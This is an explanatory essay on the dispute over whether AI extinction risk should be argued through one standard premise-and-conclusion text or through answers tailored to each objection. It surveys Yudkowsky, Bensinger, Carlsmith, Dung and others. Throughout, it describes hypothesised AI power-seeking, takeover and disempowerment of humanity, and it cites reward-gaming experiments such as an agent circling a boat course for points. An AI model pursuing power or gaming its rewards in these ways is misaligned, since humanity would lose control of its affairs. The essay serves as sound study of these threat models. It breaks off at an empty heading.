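# One standard argument or an answer to each objection: how to persuade people about AI extinction risk

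## What is the disagreement, and how did it begin?

AI extinction risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes the death of all humans. People who take this risk seriously disagree about how to explain it to people who do not. Some want a standard (or canonical) argument, which is one public text with stated premises that anyone can read and criticise. Others think that sceptics doubt the risk for different reasons, and that it is more useful to find and answer the belief that keeps a particular person from accepting it (a sticking point, or crux).

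The disagreement developed between 2021 and 2023, in chat logs, e-mails, forum posts and a conversation on Twitter. Its central figure is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He thinks humanity is on course to build an AI that kills everyone, and has been trying to explain why for about two decades.

### The case in brief

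MIRI puts the basic argument in two sentences: humans will probably soon build AIs far smarter than themselves, and that seems very dangerous. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne analyse a similar argument in *AI Survival Stories*. Its two premises are that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. A newcomer will mostly want to know why anyone believes the second premise.

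The usual answer begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do intellectual work across fields at about human level or above. Those who make the case expect such systems to go well past the human level, as AlphaZero did in Go after about a day of playing against itself. They then appeal to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, so intelligence alone does not ensure good will towards people. They also cite instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will share intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. MIRI's example is an imagined AI that wants only to make paperclips. It would have reason to kill people even without hating them, because their bodies contain atoms it could use and they might get in its way. Developers could avoid this by giving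 their systems goals that include human welfare, a task known as alignment, but MIRI thinks they are not on track to learn how. If they fail, and the system becomes strong enough to overpower humanity, it will probably do so.

A reader can reject this argument at several points. The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, not which goals current training methods tend to produce, so the argument also needs the claim that alignment is hard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, defined instrumental convergence as the thesis that sufficiently intelligent agents with "any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediary goals". Rob Bensinger (2023), in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, points out that this is too weak to support the conclusion. The argument needs the stronger claim that a wide variety of goals lead to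 strategies that kill all humans when the chance arises, which he calls catastrophic instrumental convergence. Another reader may accept all of this but doubt that any AI will gain the power to act on such a strategy.

People who agree that AI poses an extinction risk do not always have the same reasons. Hundreds of scientists, including many of the field's leaders, have endorsed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But MIRI complains that many of the reasons to think the problem is too hard for today's researchers are not widely understood, even among people who raise the alarm.

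In conversation, people often summarise their view as P(doom), the probability they give to AI causing extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The figure is convenient but leaves out their reasons. One person may say 5 per cent because they think AGI is far off, and another because they think alignment will turn out to be easy, so the two need different answers. The word "doom" can also cover outcomes that need not kill anybody. *Varieties of Doom* begins its list with "existential ennui", in which machines satisfy every human desire better than other humans can.

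### The 2021 conversations

On 5 September 2021 Yudkowsky began a series of typed conversations with Richard Ngo, a more hopeful AI safety researcher. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, moderated. The transcript, published with very little editing, shows someone looking for a sticking point and missing it at first.

Ngo said he was more optimistic partly because, at a certain point, AIs would be doing most of the work. He asked what types of AI Yudkowsky had in mind when he called alignment difficult. Before answering, Yudkowsky said that, in his experience, people who think alignment should not be hard often have a particular procedure in mind and do not see that one of its steps is very hard, so he looks for that step. Ngo replied that he had no such procedure. He was uncertain over a broad range of possibilities, and the evidence of the past decade had moved him towards expecting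 an easier problem.

About a quarter of an hour in, the two found a possible source of their disagreement. Yudkowsky had argued that the first people with AGI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone who comes later from destroying the world. Ngo suggested that the act might be using the AGI to make faster progress on alignment than humans can. Yudkowsky answered that an AI able to do this would already be among the most dangerous to run, since it would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo replied, "Okay, this seems like a crux on my end."

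Ngo and Yudkowsky took fifteen minutes to locate their disagreement. They spent much of what followed on whether an AI could become superb at mathematics or science without pursuing goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky compared this to building a system that drives red cars very well but cannot drive blue ones. Ngo proposed that they look into what doing science and taking over the world have in common. Explaining that might have settled the disagreement, but Yudkowsky said he had not had much luck explaining it to Ngo or to others.

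By November 2021 people were trying to summarise the conversations, and Yudkowsky disliked the results. On 6 November he added two comments that now appear at the top of the transcript. In one he admitted that he had come with hypotheses about Ngo's main sticking point and had pursued them when Ngo was asking about other things. On rereading, he thought this looked like he was avoiding Ngo's questions.

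In his other comment, he asked readers not to describe anything as his "MAIN idea" or "PRIMARY argument", because everybody arrives with "a different set of sticking points" and the conversation he has "changes drastically depending on that". In earlier years, he wrote, people had stuck at the orthogonality thesis, at instrumental convergence, or at the very possibility of superintelligence. By 2021 most people close to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had other sticking points. He suggested replacing "Eliezer's main reply is" with "Eliezer replied that", which reports what a reader observed instead of guessing at what is in his head.

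Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, drafted a summary that introduced Yudkowsky's "main argument", and on 6 November he sent it to Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo to check. In their e-mails, Yudkowsky asked people to stop using that label unless he had used it himself, a request that Shah resisted, though he was a sympathetic reader. Yudkowsky wrote that his answers were "customized for Richard Ngo's questions" and that he would have emphasized other points if the questions had been different.

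Shah thought this fair, but he still wanted to know what kind of argument he was summarising. It might be one of several fairly independent lines of argument, so removing it would barely change Yudkowsky's overall view. It might be the main argument with emphases peculiar to Ngo, in which case refuting it would make a big difference. Or it might be something Yudkowsky seldom thought about that had somehow become the topic. A critic would want to know which is true before spending a month on a rebuttal.

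### "AGI Ruin" and the missing list

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which many people have since treated as the fullest statement of his view. He opened it with an apology, writing that he had more than once tried and failed to put the reasons why AGI will be fatal into an orderly list. He said that readers have different ideas about why they would survive AGI, that each wants a different "obviously key" point dealt with first, and that some become loudly upset when he starts elsewhere. He had found no good solution, so he published what he called a poorly organised list of individual rants rather than publish nothing.

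This is the same observation as in the comment of the previous November, but the problem is harder in a published essay. In a conversation, Yudkowsky could at least look for Ngo's sticking point. An essay has thousands of readers and one order of presentation, so whatever comes first will seem beside the point to most of them. He responded by writing many individualised answers and collecting them in a list. In its introduction, he promises "different true things that could be said" against the various false things that different people seem to believe. Someone who holds one of those beliefs can look for the matching entry, but the entries do not form a single chain of reasoning, and he did not offer them as one.

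The list also requires some background knowledge. Yudkowsky told readers who did not already know what orthogonality and instrumental convergence are, and why they are true, that they needed a different introduction. A later version on MIRI's website replaces this notice with the two-sentence argument and short definitions of orthogonality, alignment difficulty and instrumental convergence. Whoever revised the text evidently thought that one opening could serve most newcomers, even if the objections that follow vary from person to person.

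### Chalmers asks for premises and a conclusion

David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University best known for his work on consciousness, asked on Twitter in 2023 whether there was "a canonical source" for the argument for AGI ruin, preferably "laid out as an explicit argument with premises and a conclusion". This is an ordinary request for an analytic philosopher. An argument in this form consists of numbered claims from which the conclusion is meant to follow, so a critic can accept the first claim, reject the second and give a reason.

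Yudkowsky answered, and the exchange continued. Jonathan Erhardt (2023) quotes some of Chalmers's replies in *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers*. Chalmers was "still unclear on how it all fits together into an argument", and in another reply he saw many relevant considerations but "no clear central chain of reasoning". Yudkowsky kept pointing him to lists of considerations, and Chalmers eventually proposed his own formulation. Erhardt concluded that the two had partly talked past each other, because Yudkowsky never supplied an argument in the style Chalmers was asking for. Erhardt then tried to write one himself, but noted that the numbered style is not always better than an essay.

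Bensinger, who also worked at MIRI, responded to the request in his post of 7 May 2023. He wrote that the actual reason people expect AGI ruin is "a probabilistic update based on many lines of evidence" rather than "a crisp deductive argument". He added that the observations that weighed most will differ from person to person and can be hard to draw out accurately.

An example with invented numbers makes the distinction easier to see. Suppose a conclusion rests on five premises, all of which must hold, and a reader gives each one a 90 per cent probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. The probability that all five hold is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent. If a critic persuades the reader to lower one premise to 10 per cent, the total falls to about 7 per cent. The conclusion could still be true for some other reason, but this argument would no longer give the reader much support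 for it.

Suppose instead that the reader starts at odds of one to four (20 per cent) and sees four independent pieces of evidence, each of which doubles the odds, bringing them to four to one (80 per cent). If a critic refutes one piece, the odds fall to two to one (about 67 per cent), which still leaves the reader more worried than not.

Bensinger was describing a cumulative case of this kind. If he is right, no single refutation should be expected to move a believer very far, and a believer who barely moves need not be stubborn. But much depends on whether the evidence is "independent". If all four pieces of evidence rest on one shared assumption, a critic who refutes that assumption undermines all four. Bensinger does not try to show that the many lines of evidence about AI risk are independent of each other.

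Bensinger nevertheless gave Chalmers roughly what he had asked for, an argument with five premises. He called it "pseudo-deductive" and meant it to organise discussion, so that people could say which premises they wanted to look into further. Chalmers had also asked for canonical, "or at least MIRI-canonical", cases for the premises. Bensinger collected sources but doubted that any of them counted as canonical. He knew of no good text that fully captured why MIRI's circle thought advanced AI would pursue goals at all. MIRI had never written a canonical account of why it expected early AGI to be so powerful, nor, he thought, a centralised argument that the necessary breakthroughs would not come in time. These are large gaps for an organisation that had spent so many years on the subject, and the variety of sceptics does not obviously explain them.

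The comments under Bensinger's post went much as he had hoped, and they offer some support to both sides of the dispute. One reader thought it was a leap to go from an AI that is indifferent to people to one that wants to kill them, since the AI would first need to be confident that it could replace all the human activity that keeps it running. Another objected that intelligence alone does not bring a decisive lead in technology, because inventions also need experiments. A third asked for a clearer definition of the kind of AGI in question. Yudkowsky could have pointed out that the three readers had three different sticking points. But all three raised them in response to the same fixed text, and each could say exactly which claim they found fault with.

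### Three aims

Much of the disagreement in these exchanges comes from confusing three goals a person may have in making an argument, each with its own standard of success. The person may want to explain why they believe something, let others check it, or change a listener's mind.

Someone stating their reasons for a belief only has to state them accurately, even if those reasons are of little use to anyone else. Bensinger quotes Soares as saying that his main reason for thinking alignment difficult is "my experience from actually working on these problems". That may well be true, and the experience may even be good evidence for Soares, but an outsider can't inspect it. People who want to check a case need claims that don't change and are stated so that some could turn out false. Neither is necessary for persuasion. If a listener already accepts the orthogonality thesis, a careful defence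 of it wastes their time, even if the thesis was central to the speaker's own change of mind.

Yudkowsky was mostly trying to persuade. Looking for the step that Ngo hadn't realized was hard makes sense as a way to change Ngo's mind, and so does listing replies to various errors. But when Yudkowsky objected to summaries, he was concerned with whether they stated his reasons accurately. He had chosen his replies to suit Ngo, and readers were mistaking them for the reasons behind his own belief. His complaint is fair, but it doesn't tell readers what those reasons are.

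Ngo had asked for striking predictions made in advance using Yudkowsky's notion of consequentialism, roughly reasoning that picks actions for their effects on the world. In a later written exchange, which Shah and Yudkowsky reproduce, Yudkowsky told him that this was the wrong standard, because people rightly rely on probability theory even though it has no success comparable to the prediction of Neptune's existence from Newton's theory of gravity. Ngo answered that "you have the abstraction in your head, and I don't". When Yudkowsky told him that something followed from it, he felt much as he would if the investor George Soros had told him that some event followed from Soros's theory of markets. He needed to know whether the abstraction made sense at all before asking whether it fitted the world. He would have preferred a full explanation, but predictions were his backup plan because they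 would help him to tell "crisp abstractions from evocative metaphors".

Shah also wanted something that he and his readers could check, and his question about what would follow from a refutation shows this more plainly than anything else in the record. Chalmers wanted something that philosophers could examine. As far as his published questions show, he was not asking anyone to convince him, and he did not ask how Yudkowsky had come to his beliefs. Lists of considerations were a poor reply to him because they suit a person looking for the answer to a private doubt. Bensinger came nearest to keeping the aims apart. He stated the real reasons in a couple of sentences, said that they were not deductive, and then built something for other people to check. But he also considered how it would appeal to an audience. He wrote of "human survival", a phrase he considered ambiguous, because he imagined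 that Chalmers wanted an argument whose importance a wide range of ordinary readers would see at once.

Yudkowsky's observation about sticking points, if correct, is a good reason to doubt that one text will persuade everybody. It is a much weaker reason for having no text that people can check. The summary that Shah drafted in 2021 illustrates this rather well. Shah took a conversation that Yudkowsky had fitted to one man and reduced his side of it to four steps:

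1. People will keep improving AI until they reach AGI, and then either the world is destroyed or someone uses the AI for a pivotal act.
2. Either outcome requires plans with enormous effects, and the simplest way to get such plans is to build a system that reasons about consequences.
3. Developers select for systems that do impressive things, which will eventually produce that kind of reasoning without settling what it aims at, and most aims lead to the seizure of power and to extinction.
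4. None of the methods that people have suggested for avoiding this seems to work.

Yudkowsky objected to some of the wording, especially one phrase in the third step, but in the e-mails he did not object that the steps were the wrong ones. Shah was able to use them to say where he disagreed with Yudkowsky. He strongly agreed that reasoning about consequences is a major danger. But he saw a more than trivial chance that such reasoning would be aimed at a good enough goal without much effort, and a similar chance that partial safeguards would prevent extinction until someone could carry out a pivotal act. He expected some coordination to avoid the riskiest steps. He also wished the debate had spent more time on whether limited AI systems could do better alignment research than people can, which was close to the crux Ngo had named in the first fifteen minutes. So a short fixed summary helped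 to locate a disagreement, which individualised conversation is supposed to do better. But Shah is an expert who already knew the vocabulary, and a newcomer might have got less out of the four steps.

Critics have kept asking for an argument they can check. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose opponents say their work on AI will destroy the world, wrote that they wanted to engage but had "no standard argument to respond to". They chose *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky and Soares had recently published, as the closest thing to a canonical case.

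## What would a standard argument look like, and has anyone written one?

Several people have written the kind of argument that Chalmers asked for, some of them before he asked. Their texts differ in their premises, the strength of their conclusions, and what they require of the reader, so refuting one may not refute another.

### Bensinger's five premises

Bensinger's reply to Chalmers, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, is about what he calls STEM-level AGI. This is an AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as people do. He chose that threshold because, on some definitions, GPT-4 might already have counted as AGI. His premises, slightly shortened, are these:

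1. **Instrumental pressures.** Without breakthroughs in alignment, a STEM-level AGI that understands its situation and does not value human survival as an end will, as a strong default, want to kill all humans if it can.
2. **Value loading.** Without such breakthroughs, STEM-level AGIs will, as a strong default, not value human survival as an end.
3. **High early capabilities.** Without breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination, developers will, as a strong default, scale early STEM-level AGIs to the point where they understand their situation and could kill all humans.
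4. **Conditional ruin.** If those breakthroughs very probably won't come before STEM-level AGI, then, given the premises above, early STEM-level AGI will very probably kill everyone.
5. **Inadequacy.** The breakthroughs very probably won't come in time.

He concludes that early STEM-level AGI will very probably kill all humans. He usually uses "early" to mean within five years of a developer correctly recognising that it could build such a system within a year.

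The conclusion follows because Bensinger wrote "conditional ruin" to link the other premises to it. But that link deserves scrutiny, because a strong default allows exceptions, and the exceptions add up. Suppose a reader puts instrumental pressures, value loading and high early capabilities at 85 per cent each, assuming the earlier ones hold. The chance that all three hold is then about 61 per cent. Few people would call that "very likely", so Bensinger needs readers who are surer of the premises.

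Two of the premises also combine several smaller claims. In the premise about instrumental pressures, Bensinger argues that STEM-level AGIs will pursue goals by default, that the catastrophic form of instrumental convergence holds for most goals, and that developers will find it very hard to remove the incentive to kill from any AGI strong enough for a pivotal act. He points out that the last claim is much stronger than the others because it implies that even the most safety-conscious developers will fail.

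Bensinger expects AI systems to have goals partly because a system doing original research has to pick out the few questions that bear on its problem and ignore the rest. He thinks it will be hard to keep a system that is this strategic about its own thoughts from being strategic about the outside world. By his definition, a system has a goal if it competently steers events towards particular outcomes, whether or not it has conscious wishes. A network of several AIs with people passing messages between them could have a goal in this sense.

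Bensinger makes four claims about value loading. AIs will not share human values unless somebody tries to instil them, and instilling all of them in an early AGI is close to impossible. It is also hard to instil enough of them to prevent a disaster, and hard to make an AGI want to carry out a pivotal act safely. A sceptic can accept that nobody will soon teach a machine all of human morality and still think that "do not kill everyone" is a much smaller thing to teach. Other sceptics will reject different parts of Bensinger's argument. Someone who expects decades of AGIs too weak to overpower anybody will deny his claim of high early capabilities, and someone who expects a treaty in time will deny his claim of inadequacy.

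### The version for analytic philosophers

Erhardt wrote his version in sixteen numbered steps. He builds them on the idea of a utility function, which ranks possible outcomes by how much an agent values them. The core of his argument runs as follows:

- A powerful AI will move the world a long way towards whatever its utility function ranks highest.
- Most possible utility functions are hostile to human values, so an unreliable process for choosing one will most likely choose a hostile one.
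- Developers will use gradient descent, the training method that adjusts a network little by little to reduce its errors, and gradient descent is unreliable in this respect.
- The AI will therefore most likely be hostile to human values, and will move the world accordingly.

Erhardt argues that most utility functions are hostile because resources are limited, so serving one function usually takes resources from another. He argues that gradient descent is unreliable by comparing it to natural selection, which selected for the spread of genes but gave people many other desires.

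Both supporting arguments are open to attack. Two shops on one street compete for customers without being dangerously hostile to each other, so Erhardt needs a further premise about what a much stronger competitor would do. The comparison with natural selection is weak because nobody was steering natural selection, whereas developers can look for unwanted goals and change the training. And the step from "most possible functions" to "most likely" works only if an unreliable process gives more or less random results, but a training method can miss its target and still produce something close to it.

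Erhardt warned that not all of his arguments are deductively valid, and he asked for improvements. He also included no premise about when powerful AI will arrive or whether people could stop it, which Bensinger covers under "high early capabilities" and "inadequacy". Erhardt's version is therefore easier to examine than Bensinger's but less complete.

### Carlsmith's six estimates

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), written two years earlier while Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, is the most detailed candidate for a standard argument. It makes six claims about what will happen by 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier claims are true.

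His claims are about what he calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, and it understands reasonably well what it would gain from having power over people. The right-hand column below shows the running product.

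| Claim | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
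| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's figure of about 5 per cent is correct, but it is the probability of an existential catastrophe, not strictly of extinction. He defines such a catastrophe roughly as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation. People could survive one but permanently lose control of their affairs.

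The two estimates of 40 per cent lower the total most, and Carlsmith explains both. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. But developers may only need one that behaves well in the situations it will actually encounter, and he finds it much harder to judge how difficult that would be. He expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems, and he thinks successful deception by an AI is a fairly specific behaviour that may or may not be common. On whether costly damage would grow into total disempowerment, he notes that a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is a long way from losing control of the world.

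In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. He did not give new figures for the six claims, but fairly small changes would produce that increase. For example, raising the first estimate from 65 to 80 per cent and both 40 per cent estimates to 55 would give a product of about 12 per cent. He had already warned that his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood, and that his high-end figures for the claims gave about 40 per cent.

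Carlsmith hoped that putting numbers on the claims would make disagreement more productive, and in at least one case it did. His appendix compresses the argument into three claims: APS systems become feasible by 2070, aligning them is much harder than building misaligned ones that look attractive, and the misaligned ones cause an existential catastrophe. He gave these 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which multiply to about 5 per cent. Soares gave nearly the same three claims 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about 77 per cent. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he thought this difference stark enough to show a real disagreement about the subject itself.

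Soares's estimate for timing is only about 1.3 times Carlsmith's, but his estimate for the difficulty of alignment is 2.7 times as high, and his estimate that misaligned systems would bring catastrophe is nearly five times as high. Arguing with either man about when AGI will come would therefore do little to narrow their disagreement, although Soares said he would give much better odds if it came after 2070.

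### Do long chains push the answer down?

Yudkowsky and others think Carlsmith's method is biased, and call the mistake the multiple stage fallacy. They object to the probabilities people assign to each step, not to multiplying them. Someone who is uncomfortable going above 80 per cent for any claim will give a ten-step argument no more than about 11 per cent, however good it is.

Carlsmith anticipated this worry and divided it into three problems. People may not properly imagine that the earlier premises are true when they judge the later ones, so they treat the premises as less connected than they are. The product may depend on how many premises the author happened to use. And the conclusion may be true even if one of the premises is false, so the product may be only a lower bound on its probability.

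Bensinger pressed the objection in the comments under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, where Carlsmith shared the draft in April 2021. He pointed out that a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe means 95 per cent confidence that there will be none, which seemed very high to him. He argued that if a claim is true, a long and careful study of it should not end in 94 per cent confidence that it is false, unless something was wrong with the method. He acknowledged that a claim can deserve such a low figure when it requires many unlikely things. For example, a person about to draw from an urn with seventeen colours of ball is right not to expect magenta. But his initial guess was that the multiple stage fallacy explained much of his disagreement with Carlsmith.

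Carlsmith replied that he took the objection seriously but didn't think refusing to divide a claim would solve the problem, because people can overlook how many separate things have to happen when they make a single forecast. He asked for examples of catastrophes that his premises miss, and he doubted that these made up more than about half of the risk. If he was right, allowing for them would at most double his figure, to about 10 per cent.

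He also offered his three-claim version as a partial check, since it too comes out at about 5 per cent. This is weak evidence, because the shorter version was not an independent estimate. He admitted that he had tried to keep the versions consistent and was by then used to thinking in six steps. His old figures for incentives and alignment difficulty multiply to 32 per cent, and he gave the claim that replaced them 35 per cent. His old figures for the last three claims multiply to 25 per cent, and he gave their replacement 20 per cent.

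Gregory Lewis, another commenter on the forum post, defended the method itself. He wrote that good forecasters often break a question into steps because people tend to overestimate the chance that a suggestive beginning will lead to something dramatic. He added that people can also go wrong in the other direction, by listing several paths to an event, judging each not too improbable, and concluding that the event must be highly likely.

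Which outcome an argument divides into steps matters at least as much as the number of steps. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* criticises Carlsmith for asking how the world might avoid a catastrophe rather than how it might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. In an invented example, catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, each with a probability of 80 per cent given the ones before it, so the risk is about 33 per cent. If safety instead requires five things to go right, again at 80 per cent each, the risk is about 67 per cent. Someone equally cautious about every step can therefore halve or double their estimate of the risk by changing which outcome they divide.

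The same quarrel arose over a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. He divided the argument for doom into five stages, multiplied their probabilities, and got a low number. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* accuses him of the multiple stage fallacy, although he had anticipated the charge and replied that he was estimating each stage on the assumption that the others had already failed. This is the right procedure, but an outsider can judge whether he followed it well only by looking at the stages one at a time.

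The objection is best treated as a warning about a likely bias, but it doesn't show how large the bias is. Soares suspected that the fallacy had made even his own 77 per cent a bit too low. Yet he multiplied the probabilities of three claims and still got a figure about seventeen times Carlsmith's, while Carlsmith had reached almost the same result with three claims as with six. So the length of the chain explains little of the gap. Carlsmith had predicted this, doubting that people who disliked his total would agree with his figures for the premises.

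### The academic versions

In 2024 the philosopher Leonard Dung published a shorter argument, "The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI". It has four main premises. First, by 2100 it will be practically possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity. Second, if it is possible, people will build it, because of incentives and failures of coordination. Third, some of this AI will be misaligned, since alignment looks technically hard and many different actors might build such systems. Fourth, the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity, because doing so is useful for a wide range of goals. Dung concludes that humanity will be disempowered by 2100.

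Dung's argument covers much the same ground as Carlsmith's report, but Dung argues that each step will happen, while Carlsmith gives each a probability. A sceptic who thinks Dung's third premise is only quite likely can't accept his argument, but could still use Carlsmith's with a different probability. Dung also concludes that an AI that can disempower humanity and tries to do so will succeed. A reader might object that other AIs, working for people, could obstruct it.

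Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the theorems that some authors cite for the premise that artificial agents will tend to seek power. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review for philosophers, collect further objections, including those of Eric Drexler and Ben Goertzel. Drexler argues that people can build advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense. Goertzel argues that safety depends on the goals that future systems will actually have. Human intentions and training methods will constrain those goals, so what is true of most possible goals may not matter much. This is also the best reply to Erhardt's step from "most possible" to "most likely".

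Bales and colleagues find two influential arguments in the literature. One is the problem of power-seeking, which they present as answers to four questions: why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that might be catastrophic, and why anybody would deploy them. The other is the singularity hypothesis, the claim that human-level AI will lead rapidly to systems far more capable than any person. If true, it is one reason to expect AIs that could seize power. But the power-seeking argument doesn't depend on it, because AIs might also gain power by being very numerous or because people hand it over to them. Showing that there will be no sudden leap in ability would therefore remove only one of several reasons to think AIs could gain power.

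Bales and colleagues can point to small experiments as well as thought experiments to support the claim that developers may fail to control what they build. One team rewarded an AI for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to steer in circles collecting points without trying to win the race. Another team trained an AI to gather virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to pick up shields, and kept collecting them even where there were no monsters. Neither experiment showed an AI seeking power, so these results support only the claim that training can produce goals nobody intended. Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat the arguments in their review as attempts to establish plausibility, not proof or a very high probability.

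The shortest version comes from two critics, the philosophers Müller and Cannon, who reduced the standard argument to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect that humans could not control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI is an existential risk. Müller and Cannon objected that the premises use "intelligence" in different senses. In the first it means general ability in virtually every field, including ethics, while in the second it means skill at achieving whatever one wants. They argued that an AI with the first kind of intelligence would reflect on its goals and see that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong.

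Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that skill at achieving goals is enough for both premises. He imagines an AI that wants only paperclips wondering whether to care about ecosystems instead. It would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, because that is the only standard it has. Keeping its present goal would nearly always lead to more, so it would keep it. He allows for exceptions, such as a stronger AI threatening to destroy it and all its paperclips unless it changed its goal, and promising it 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it did.

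Müller and Cannon also complained that the standard account arbitrarily lets the AI think of robbing a bank but not of keeping a promise. Häggström replies that the AI can consider any thought a person can, but need not accept it as true. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", a Go-playing AI will correctly judge that keeping a promise is no better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins. This reply works only if "better" has no meaning apart from the AI's own goal. Häggström recognises that moral realists, who think some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants, may disagree, and he leaves that question partly unsettled.

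Because the argument has only two premises, Müller and Cannon could identify the exact word they distrusted, and Häggström could defend the argument on that point. But so short an argument leaves out a good deal, including any reason to expect real systems to have bad goals. Carlsmith's report is harder to attack in this way because the orthogonality thesis is not one of his six premises. His last premise is that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, and there he considers the idea that intelligent minds might converge on good goals. He adds in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis is compatible with strong links between intelligence and goals in practice, a point he says he first heard from Chalmers.

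### MIRI's essay and book

MIRI published "The Problem" in 2025, with Bensinger as the main author, for governments and voters who had not followed the subject. The essay makes five points in this order:

1. AI progress will not stop at the human level.
2. Superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue goals.
3. They are very likely to be the wrong goals.
4. Building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.
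5. An aggressive policy response can still prevent the catastrophe.

MIRI's argument keeps most of Bensinger's material from 2023 but moves the question of capabilities from third place to first. This makes sense for newcomers, who have little reason to worry about a machine's goals if they think it will never be cleverer than people. The conclusion is stronger than any of the academic ones. MIRI calls extinction the default outcome if governments do not intervene, and says its research leadership puts the probability above 90 per cent in that case.

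The essay works poorly for some readers, including people who share much of MIRI's concern. Commenters objected to a passage claiming that AI vastly outperforms humans at a task as soon as it can do it at all, or very soon afterwards. One answered that this was not true of chess, mathematics or writing code, and a defender of the essay conceded that the wording was hyperbolic. The exaggeration matters because the critics expect a period of perhaps a few years in which AIs are about as able as people and can help with safety research. One thought three such years would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. Readers who expect such a period will find a step missing from the essay, even if MIRI is right that the period would not save anyone. Other commenters expect markets and institutions to keep many competing AIs in check. The essay has little that addresses their view, mainly a reply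 to the economic argument that a superior party still gains by trading with a weaker one.

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a still wider audience. In the first part, they argue that intelligence gave humans their power over the world and that engineers grow modern AIs without understanding them. They say training will produce systems with strange wants that nobody chose, and people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence that had such wants. In the second part, they tell a story of how one such AI might cause extinction. In the third, they explain why they consider the engineering problem so hard and call for an international halt. The chapters open with parables, and the book has no numbered list of premises.

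The book's title states its conclusion, except for the qualification that the builders use something like present methods and understanding. The claim is conditional, so a reader who thinks superintelligence is a century away can accept it without being alarmed. The book is less useful to someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent and wants to know whether that is reasonable. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such a person is badly wrong, whereas Carlsmith shows how a careful person could arrive at that figure and why it would still be disturbing. Philosophers who want premises will have to extract them from the book.

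### One argument or several?

| Text | Conclusion | Reader it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Bensinger | Early STEM-level AGI very probably kills everyone | Philosophers willing to learn MIRI's vocabulary |
| Erhardt | A powerful AI will most likely be hostile to human values | Analytic philosophers |
| Carlsmith | About 5%, later over 10%, for existential catastrophe by 2070 | Patient readers comfortable with probabilities |
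| Dung | Humanity loses power by 2100 | Academic philosophers |
| Bales and colleagues | Catastrophe is plausible | Philosophers new to the subject |
| "The Problem" | Extinction is the default without government action | Policymakers and voters |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Superintelligence built with present methods kills everyone | The general public |

These texts share an outline, which starts with capable AI that has the wrong goals and ends with that AI seizing power. In that loose sense, there is a standard argument.

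In Chalmers's stricter sense there are several standard arguments, because the premises of one text cannot be swapped for those of another. Even a sympathetic reader tends to rearrange the version they start from. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) takes Carlsmith's argument as a reference point but maps it onto separate claims about situational awareness, misalignment and power-seeking, and notes that these are not identical to his premises. Some of these writers would reject each other's arguments. Bensinger calls it a strong default that AGIs will not value human survival, and Dung argues that misaligned powerful AI will be built. Carlsmith believed the danger was serious, but in 2021 he put a 40 per cent probability on his own claim that aligned systems would be much harder to build, which made him a sceptic by the standards of MIRI's argument.

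## How much do sceptics' objections differ?

Yudkowsky's reason for giving individualised answers was that different people get stuck at different points in the argument. Surveys and interviews can partly test this claim. A few standard texts could answer nearly everyone if most sceptics share one or two objections, but if objections vary widely, any short text will leave most readers' objections unanswered. Most of the evidence comes from AI researchers, who are hardly typical sceptics, though many of them have definite reasons for their doubts.

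### Two clusters of belief

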